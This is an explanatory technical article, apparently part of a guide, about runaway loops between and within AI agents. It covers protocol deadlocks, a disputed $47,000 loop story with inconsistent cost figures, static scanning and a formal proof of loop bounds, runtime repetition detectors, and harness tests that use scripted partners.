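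The protocol doesn't limit how often a task can move between "working" and "input required", so an agent that keeps asking questions can keep a task open forever, and each change of state will be valid. A closed task can't restart, but the requester can immediately open a new one about the same subject.

Two tasks can also block each other. Suppose the lamp shop's agent asks a courier's agent to trace a parcel. The courier's agent needs the parcel's weight, so it opens a task with the shop's agent. The shop's agent doesn't have the weight and asks the courier's agent to look it up in the tracking record. Both tasks now have the status "input required", and each agent is waiting for the other. According to Shekkizhar and colleagues, current agent communication systems cannot distinguish a request that is still pending from a deadlock like this one.

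The requester can try to cancel the task. According to Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1*, it should then expect no more updates on the task, but only "if supported". Even a "canceled" status in Agno's framework only acknowledges the intention to cancel and doesn't prove that an active worker has stopped, according to Agno's *Cancel Agent Task*.

Each side therefore has to enforce its own limits:

| Problem | What the requester can do alone | What the other side can do alone |
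|---|---|---|
| The questions never end | Answer a fixed number, then cancel | Ask a fixed number, then mark the task "failed" |
| No answer arrives | Set a deadline and continue without the result | Set a deadline for input, then mark the task "failed" |
| The cancel request has no effect | Ignore late results and withdraw any access it granted | Stop its own workers before reporting "canceled" |
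| New tasks restart the count | Count every task that belongs to the same job | Count tasks and spending for each verified customer |

If the shop stops after 10 messages and the courier after 50, the exchange ends at 10. The courier's agent may keep writing, but the shop's harness can refuse its messages without calling a model. The shop doesn't need the courier's agreement to do this. It shouldn't tie the limit to a task number or label that the courier chooses, because the courier could then get another 10 messages by changing the label.

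These limits don't make the result correct. In their 2,500 runs, Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source. If the courier's agent reports that the parcel has arrived and closes the task, the exchange ends, but the shop's customer may not have received the parcel.

### The eleven-day, $47,000 loop

The best-known loop between agents supposedly ran for eleven days and cost $47,000. The story comes from one developer, but tutorials, including freeCodeCamp's, retell it as fact.

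Anhaia's *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* traces the story to a Medium article, which Tech Startups picked up in November 2025. RapidFlow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* names the developer as Teja Kusireddy. According to the first-person account, which Data Party THU reposted as *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, the team ran four agents built with LangChain, and an endless conversation between agents pushed up the bill. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* notes that the article also promotes GetOnStack, the author's own infrastructure product for running agents.

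The story changed as people retold it. Tech Startups gave the four agents separate roles (research, analysis, verification and summary), but according to Anhaia, the original mentions only "four LangChain agents". In the repost, the team watched the bill climb, but in Anhaia's version nobody noticed until the invoice arrived.

The costs in the account also don't add up to its $47,000 total. The weekly figures of $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400 come to $25,658. The other $21,342 may have come after the fourth week, but the usual list of costs doesn't include it. An eleven-day loop also can't have caused four weeks of rising bills. If the loop ended with the fourth week, it began in the third, so something else caused the sevenfold rise from the first week to the second.

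The growing conversation history does not explain the rise either. If one conversation makes calls at a steady pace and resends everything each time, its weekly costs grow roughly in the ratio 1:3:5:7, so the fourth week would cost about seven times as much as the first. In the account, it cost 145 times as much. More users, more conversations or several loops at once could explain the difference. The loop may well have happened, but the figures are too unreliable to show what such a loop normally costs.

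The pattern itself is believable, because it is the checker and the writer again. In Anhaia's telling, the analysis agent asked for clarification, the verification agent sent more instructions, the analysis agent expanded its work and asked for confirmation, and the verification agent requested changes. Nobody owned the exit. Taking the story and its weekly costs at face value, different rules would have stopped it at very different times:

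| Rule | When it would have stopped the loop | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Three rounds, then ask a person | After the third round, probably within minutes | One counter covers both agents |
| Refuse a repeated request | At the second request | The wording is identical |
| $50 per conversation | After about 81 minutes at the third week's rate of spending | The loop is one conversation and accounts for all the spending |
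| $1,000 for the whole system | On the last day of week two, before a loop that began in week three | The budget covers all four agents |

The limit on rounds is the best of these because it needs no prices and doesn't depend on the wording. Anhaia prefers a check for repeated requests, saying it would have caught the loop on the second pass because the verification agent kept sending "effectively the same" request. But the suggested check compares digital fingerprints of the text, which change if even one comma does. Anhaia also writes that a $50 cap would have ended the loop in the first week. That could be true only if the loop was already running that week, but then its eleven days would have ended before the fourth week, which was the most expensive.

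A more serious weakness of Anhaia's sample code is that its three counters start from zero each time the program calls the function that runs an agent. The code uses them to limit an agent to ten steps and one dollar, and to stop it if it repeats a tool call. If the analysis agent's question starts a run of the verification agent, and the reply starts a new run of the analysis agent, every run gets ten new steps and another dollar. The two agents could continue for eleven days without reaching any of the limits. To stop them, the program would have to create the counters once, when the job begins, and pass them with every message.

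## Checking that a loop has an effective limit

Someone skimming Anhaia's sample code would see three limits, yet two agents running it could talk for eleven days. Hou, Wang and colleagues searched real projects for faults of this kind in *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026). They define an infinite agentic loop as a path through a program that can keep triggering model calls, tool calls or other agents with no effective limit. Such a loop may well end after two rounds on most days, but it counts as infinite because the code permits it to continue.

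A loop with a visible exit can still have no limit if reaching that exit depends on the model's output. A cap may also cover only part of what repeats. For example, a cap on steps per run doesn't limit the total number of steps if an evaluator can keep restarting the run.

### An exit that depends on the model

One of Hou and colleagues' examples comes from Bisheng, a project on GitHub. The function sends messages to a model from the company Moonshot and handles the model's web searches. Simplified, it looks like this:

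```
finish_reason = None
while finish_reason is None or finish_reason == "tool_calls":
    reply = call_model(messages)
    finish_reason = reply.finish_reason
    for call in reply.tool_calls:
        if call.name == "$web_search":
            messages += [reply, result_of(call)]
        else:
            break                  # leaves the for loop only
return reply
```

When the model answers in plain text, the finish reason changes and the outer loop ends. When the model requests a search, the program adds the request and its result to the messages and calls the model again. The program doesn't count the searches or set a timeout, so the loop runs for as long as the model keeps requesting searches.

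The `break` ends only the inner loop, so it does not give the outer loop a second exit. If the model requests some other tool, the program adds nothing to the messages. The finish reason is still "tool_calls", so the program sends the same messages again.

This loop is also hard to notice from outside because it sits inside the code that wraps the model, and the rest of the application treats the whole function as a single model call. A harness with a limit of ten steps would count one step here, however many searches ran. The fix is to replace the `while` with a loop that runs at most, say, ten times, and to decide what the function returns if the tenth reply still contains a search request.

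### Searching code for loops without a limit

Hou and colleagues built a tool, IAL-SCAN, that looks for such loops in Python code without running it. It works in four steps:

1. It lists the loops, model calls, tool calls, exits and limits in a project, and every place where the program adds to data that carries over to the next round. Some loops don't look like loops in the code. In LangGraph, for instance, a developer can create one by declaring that one function leads to another. IAL-SCAN therefore includes a description of how each of eight frameworks behaves.
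2. It joins these parts into a graph, with an arrow wherever one part can lead to another.
3. It finds the cycles in the graph, leaving out the exits. It keeps a cycle only if the program can reach it from an agent's starting point and if the cycle contains agent actions, costly calls or growing data.
4. For each cycle, it works out what determines whether the program goes round again, then checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count.

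In Bisheng, the cycle runs from the outer loop to the model call, then to the growing list of messages, and back to the outer loop. IAL-SCAN reports this cycle because its only exit depends on the finish reason.

The researchers ran the tool on 6,549 projects from GitHub. The four steps flagged 340 cycles in 264 projects. GPT-5.5 then discarded those that looked harmless, and two of the researchers reviewed the remaining 74 by hand. They confirmed 68 faults in 47 projects. The other six cycles did have a limit that the tool had missed, such as a counter outside the loop.

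| What can repeat without a limit | Confirmed faults |
|---|---|
| Retries after an error or a rejected result | 17 |
| Tool calls | 16 |
| Chat between several agents | 14 |
| Steps in a workflow | 9 |
| Messages that re-enter the agent | 7 |
| Runs restarted by a runner, a delegating agent or an evaluator | 5 |

LiteRAG has a typical retry fault. Its planner asks a model for a plan, ignores any error in reading the answer, and asks again until it gets an answer it can read. An assistant published by NVIDIA has a similar fault in its tool loop. If the model returns an empty reply, the program adds the message "Respond with a real output." and tries again, with no limit on attempts. Both loops probably end quickly in ordinary use, which may be why their developers never noticed the missing limit. They become dangerous when the model fails the same way every time, or when a user deliberately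 sends input that makes it fail.

A general coding agent can do some of this work. Hou and colleagues gave Codex, running GPT-5.5, three minutes for each of the 264 projects. It found 50 of the 68 faults, but it raised 140 alerts, used about 34 times as many tokens as IAL-SCAN, and ran out of time or failed in 75 projects. When they sent files to GPT-5.5 one at a time, it found only 23 faults, but this method covered only 12,958 of the 34,634 files and truncated some of those.

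The comparison favours IAL-SCAN because it covers only projects that IAL-SCAN had flagged, and the 68 faults are ones it had already found there. When the researchers reviewed the alerts that only the other two methods had raised, they confirmed seven more faults. Codex might also have done better if given more than three minutes. A developer with one project to check could reasonably ask a coding agent to trace every cycle and name the limit that covers it.

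The 47 affected projects are 0.7% of the total, but the true share is probably higher. IAL-SCAN reads only Python, handles only eight frameworks, and accepts a framework's default as a limit even if that default is thousands of steps. Nobody reviewed the 6,285 projects in which it flagged nothing. GPT-5.5's filtering may also have discarded real faults, since in two repeat runs on the same 340 cycles it discarded four and eight of the faults that the reviewers had confirmed. The reviewers confirmed faults by reading code, so the study can't show how often these loops run away in practice.

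### A proof that a counted loop ends

A search can miss faults, whereas a proof would settle the matter for every run. Qin Liu (2026), in *λ_A*, offers one for loops with a counter. λ_A is a version of the lambda calculus, a minimal formal language in which programs are built from functions. It adds model calls, tool calls and a loop written fixₙ, where n is the number of rounds left. If e is the body of the loop and v is its input, two rules define how the loop runs:

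fix₀ e v → v

fixₙ e v → e (fixₙ₋₁ e) v, for n > 0

When the counter is zero, the loop returns its input. Otherwise the body runs once and receives a copy of the loop with the counter reduced by one. If the body calls this copy, the next round begins.

Liu proves by induction that fixₙ e v ends after at most n rounds, assuming every model call and tool call ends. When n = 0, there are no rounds. When n is larger, the body runs once and then calls the copy, which takes at most n − 1 rounds, so the total is at most 1 + (n − 1) = n. An agent with a limit of 20 therefore stops after at most 20 rounds, even if the model never signals completion.

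A bound on cost follows:

total cost ≤ n × (cost of the most expensive call)

In Liu's example, 20 steps at $0.01 per call can cost at most $0.20. The theory has been checked with Coq, a program that checks proofs, but no such check can establish that a particular agent satisfies the theory's assumptions, and real agents can violate four of them.

The assumption that every call ends is false when a tool hangs. A counter can't stop a loop that never reaches the next round, so each call also needs a timeout. Liu acknowledges that real services have timeouts and rate limits, which the theory leaves out.

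The proof also assumes that the body calls its copy at most once per round. The rules of λ_A don't enforce this, and a body that calls its copy twice is perfectly valid. Each call then starts a separate loop with n − 1 rounds left, so the largest possible number of rounds R is

R(0) = 0 and R(n) = 1 + 2 · R(n − 1), which gives R(n) = 2ⁿ − 1.

For n = 3 this is 7 rounds, and for n = 20 it is 1,048,575. The program still ends, because no chain of calls is longer than n, but at one cent per round, a run with n = 20 could cost $10,485.75 instead of 20 cents.

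When agents can start subagents, a limit passed from parent to child may not restrict the total number of agents. If every agent may start two others, and each of those gets a limit one lower than its parent's, a limit of 20 restricts the depth of the tree but allows over a million agents. An agent that can re-enter as a tool contributed to 17 of the 68 faults that Hou and colleagues confirmed. To limit the total, all the agents have to share one counter instead of each receiving a copy.

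The cost bound also assumes one paid call per round, but a round usually contains a model call and a tool call. Liu counts two paid calls per round when testing the bound, which raises the maximum for 20 steps to $0.40.

Finally, the cost per call has to be the highest that any call can reach during the run, not the first call's, because the harness resends a growing history. By the earlier formula, 20 calls that start at one cent could cost $2.10 without caching, more than ten times the $0.20 in the example.

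A developer can get a safer bound from numbers that can't grow. Let N be the most model calls the whole job can make, including those by subagents and retries. Let W be the context window and L the limit on the length of a reply, both in tokens, and let p and q be the prices per token for reading and writing. Then

cost of model calls ≤ N · (W · p + L · q)

A loop limited to 20 calls, with a context window of 200,000 tokens and replies of up to 4,000 tokens, can cost at most $13.20 plus the price of any paid tools. This assumes illustrative prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Most runs would cost far less, but the maximum is the figure to compare with the budget.

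### What configuration files leave out

Liu also built a checker for configuration files, in which developers specify an agent's model, instructions, tools and step limit. It found at least one error in 786 of 835 files from GitHub, or 94.1%. Most of these errors have little to do with endless loops. The checker reports any part missing from the file, but developers often define that part elsewhere. In CrewAI, which accounts for 53% of the files, they define tools in Python code, for example.

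To see how many of the errors were real, Liu checked 50 of them in projects that use other frameworks. In 23 cases, the Python code or a setting elsewhere supplied the missing part, so 54% of the reported errors were real. When the checker could also read the Python code, 27 of the 28 errors it still reported were real. In a larger sample of 175, the combined check made no false reports. However, for the CrewAI files in that sample, Liu judged the answers from general knowledge of the framework instead of inspecting each project.

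In 483 of the 835 files, the agent had no tool for ending its run. The framework ends the run by other means in 300 of these, and another 95 had a cap on iterations. The remaining 88 files, or 10.5% of all 835, had neither.

This is about 15 times the 0.7% that Hou and colleagues found, but they counted a project only if they could trace a complete cycle in its code and confirm by hand that no limit covered it. Liu counted files that mention no way of stopping, and some of those agents probably have a limit in their Python code. A configuration check is a quick way to find agents that deserve a closer look, but it can't prove that an agent has no limit.

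### Repeated calls while the agent runs

Even a working limit may allow hundreds of wasted calls before it stops a stuck agent. Harnesses can detect signs of trouble during the run and respond sooner.

The simplest sign that an agent is stuck is a repeated tool call with the same arguments. *Agent Stuck Detector*, a manual page for the open-source coding agent OpenHands, describes a rule that reacts when the same action produces the same result four times or an error three times. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness that keeps fingerprints of the last 20 calls and catches a loop within three repetitions. Its developers added this check after an agent kept trying to read a file that didn't exist.

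Small differences in how a rule counts repeated calls can determine whether it catches a loop. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) sends a reminder after five identical calls in a row, and any different call restarts the count. An agent that alternates between reading a file and running a test would never trigger it. OpenHands has a separate rule for two alternating actions. *Doom Loop Detection*, a manual page from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, describes a count that continues even if the agent uses other tools in between.

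All these rules miss a loop in which the arguments change slightly, for example because the model adds a new timestamp to each call. OpenRouter therefore lets developers specify which arguments to compare. OpenHands compares the agent's stated thought along with the action, so it might not detect an agent that keeps running the same command but gives a new reason each time.

Repetition is a warning sign, but it does not prove that a run will fail. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as any call that repeats an earlier one and gets the same result. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 47.6% of runs with a loop and 11.7% of runs without one. More than half of the runs with a loop therefore succeeded, and a rule that ended each run at its first repeat would have stopped them too early.

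Repeated actions can be a much more serious sign in a weaker decision-maker. In *Stop Going in Circles*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a fast model that picks from a list of possible actions without writing out its reasoning. In 64 of 100 navigation tasks, Jev took the same action at least three times in the same situation, and it solved only 3 of those tasks. It solved all 36 of the others. The right threshold therefore depends on the model and the task.

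A repetition check that also requires identical results still raises false alarms when an agent uses a tool to monitor a long job, because the tool returns "still running" until the job ends. It is better to exempt that tool from the check and give the job a deadline.

A harness that blocks repeated calls still needs another rule to end the loop. Chen and colleagues tested a harness that refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result with a warning. Qwen3-8B still tried to repeat a call in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker, and used slightly more tokens. OpenRouter warns that a model can keep retrying a blocked call forever if no other rule stops it.

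Yu and colleagues tried two ways of making Jev pick a different action whenever it was about to repeat itself a third time. Both nearly eliminated the repeats on the navigation tasks, but success rose only from 39% to 62%. Success reached 97% when the harness instead let DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model that can reason, take the next two actions.

The detector should keep its own record of calls, separate from the conversation history. On one benchmark, Qwen3-8B repeated itself in 29.0% of tasks with its full history and in 57.3% when the harness summarised older messages. A detector that read only the summarised history could miss these more frequent repeats.

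### Near-identical messages, cost and lack of progress

Comparing the meaning of messages instead of their exact text catches agents that repeat themselves in new words. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests converting each step into an embedding and treating a similarity above 0.95 as near-repetition. This would probably catch two agents that keep thanking each other in different ways. It could also stop the lamp shop's writer and checker while they were making progress, because a recall notice with one wrong digit in the return address is almost identical to the corrected version.

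This risk is real, because agents often search by making small variations on a call. Chen and colleagues found that, with the full history, 75.7% of Qwen3-8B's tasks contained near-duplicate calls, which were more common in the tasks it solved than in those it failed.

Checks on the text within a single reply can also raise false alarms. In *[Bug] False positive in Agent Looping detection*, a user of the code editor Cursor reported asking for an internet address in binary. The address contained a run of more than 80 zeros, so the editor flagged the model as stuck and cut off the answer. A Cursor employee agreed that it looked like a false positive.

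A narrower rule reduces such mistakes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the harness looks for three or more submitted answers with no other work in between. It then uses a model to check whether the answers mean the same thing, and ends the run only if they do.

The length of a run is easy to monitor, and monitoring it catches loops whatever their wording, but hard tasks also run long. *ProcCtrlBench* (2026), a benchmark of how coding agents work, notes that long runs aren't inherently defective, especially when an agent is debugging a whole project. In the shop's 1,000 refund conversations, an alert after the fifteenth call would go off 30 times, and ten of those alerts would be false. That is acceptable if the alert sends the conversation to an employee for review, but not if it cancels the refund.

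*TokenEconomizer* (2026) uses a rule that takes little compute to pick out suspicious runs, then a model to judge them. The model receives the last 24 actions and the run's length compared with a typical run. Its prompt tells it to let the agent continue if there is any sign of progress. This will let some loops continue, which is reasonable as long as a hard limit eventually stops them.

The time since an agent last made progress is the most direct measure, provided that "progress" means progress on the task. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a draft standard for reporting what agents are doing, points out that an agent can keep signalling that it is alive while its main loop is blocked. The standard adds a progress counter, and the server marks an agent as stalled if the counter doesn't rise for a set time. But every model call, tool call or message raises the counter, so two agents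 that kept thanking each other would never appear stalled.

To catch a loop in which agents keep thanking each other, the developer has to measure something that the thanks don't change, such as the number of requirements the draft still fails. But such a measure can also stay the same during useful work. An agent may read code for 20 steps before it makes the edit that gets five failing tests to pass, and generating an image takes longer than writing a sentence. The time allowed without progress should therefore depend on the kind of task.

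These checks only detect whether an agent is stuck, so an agent can make mistakes without triggering them. *Cadence* (2026) tested a rule-based monitor on 300 coding tasks. Agents failed 152 of them, and in 35 of those failures the monitor never reacted. In those 35, the agents had changed the wrong part of the code, written a faulty fix or fixed only part of the problem.

An agent can also do damage before it repeats itself. In Yu and colleagues' cooking game, GPT-6 Astra solved all 100 games when it made every decision. When it took over only after Jev repeated itself, the pair solved 83, and all 17 failures followed an irreversible action by Jev. Irreversible actions therefore need approval beforehand.

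### Testing with a partner that never agrees

Real models are poorly suited to testing a loop's limit because they usually behave well. If one conversation in 1,000 would loop, a test of 100 conversations has about a 90% chance of showing no loops. A better test keeps the real harness but replaces the model with a short script that misbehaves every time. This test also costs almost nothing to run.

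*RADAgent* (2026), which describes an agent for processing genetic data, includes such a test. Its harness sends a "nudge" when the model keeps repeating a tool call, and it also has a cap on calls. In the test, one scripted model repeated itself until it received a nudge, and the run then ended at turn 4. Another ignored every nudge and ran until it hit the cap. In real use, the nudge ended 12 of 14 loops and the other two reached the cap.

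For the lamp shop's recall notice, the scripted checker could be a single function:

```
def never_agrees(draft, requirements):
    return [f"objection {random_number()}"]    # new wording each time

run = recall_exchange(writer=any_draft, checker=never_agrees)
assert run.turns == 8                          # four drafts, four reviews
assert run.outcome == "sent to a person"
```

The objection changes each time so that a check for repeated text can't end the exchange before the limit does. The last line matters because a run can stop on time and still report the wrong result. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) recommends naming every way a run can end and never counting an error as a success.

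The same method works for the other faults:

| Scripted behaviour | What the harness should do |
|---|---|
| The partner replies to the closing message | Store the reply without calling a model |
| The model requests a tool in every reply, with new arguments each time | End the turn at the step limit |
| A tool never returns | End the call at its timeout, and let the user stop the run before then |
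| Every agent starts two subagents | Keep the whole job under one ceiling |
| A scheduler restarts the run after it reaches its limit | Continue the old count instead of starting a new one |
| A status check returns "still running" nine times, then "done" | Let the run finish |

The last row tests for a false alarm, because a harness that stops far too early could pass every other test.

The tests themselves also need to be checked. Liu tested the configuration checker by deliberately breaking ten working configurations, and it found all 42 faults. A developer can similarly remove one limit at a time and confirm that the matching test fails. The test should have its own timeout, because without the limit the scripted partner will keep objecting forever.
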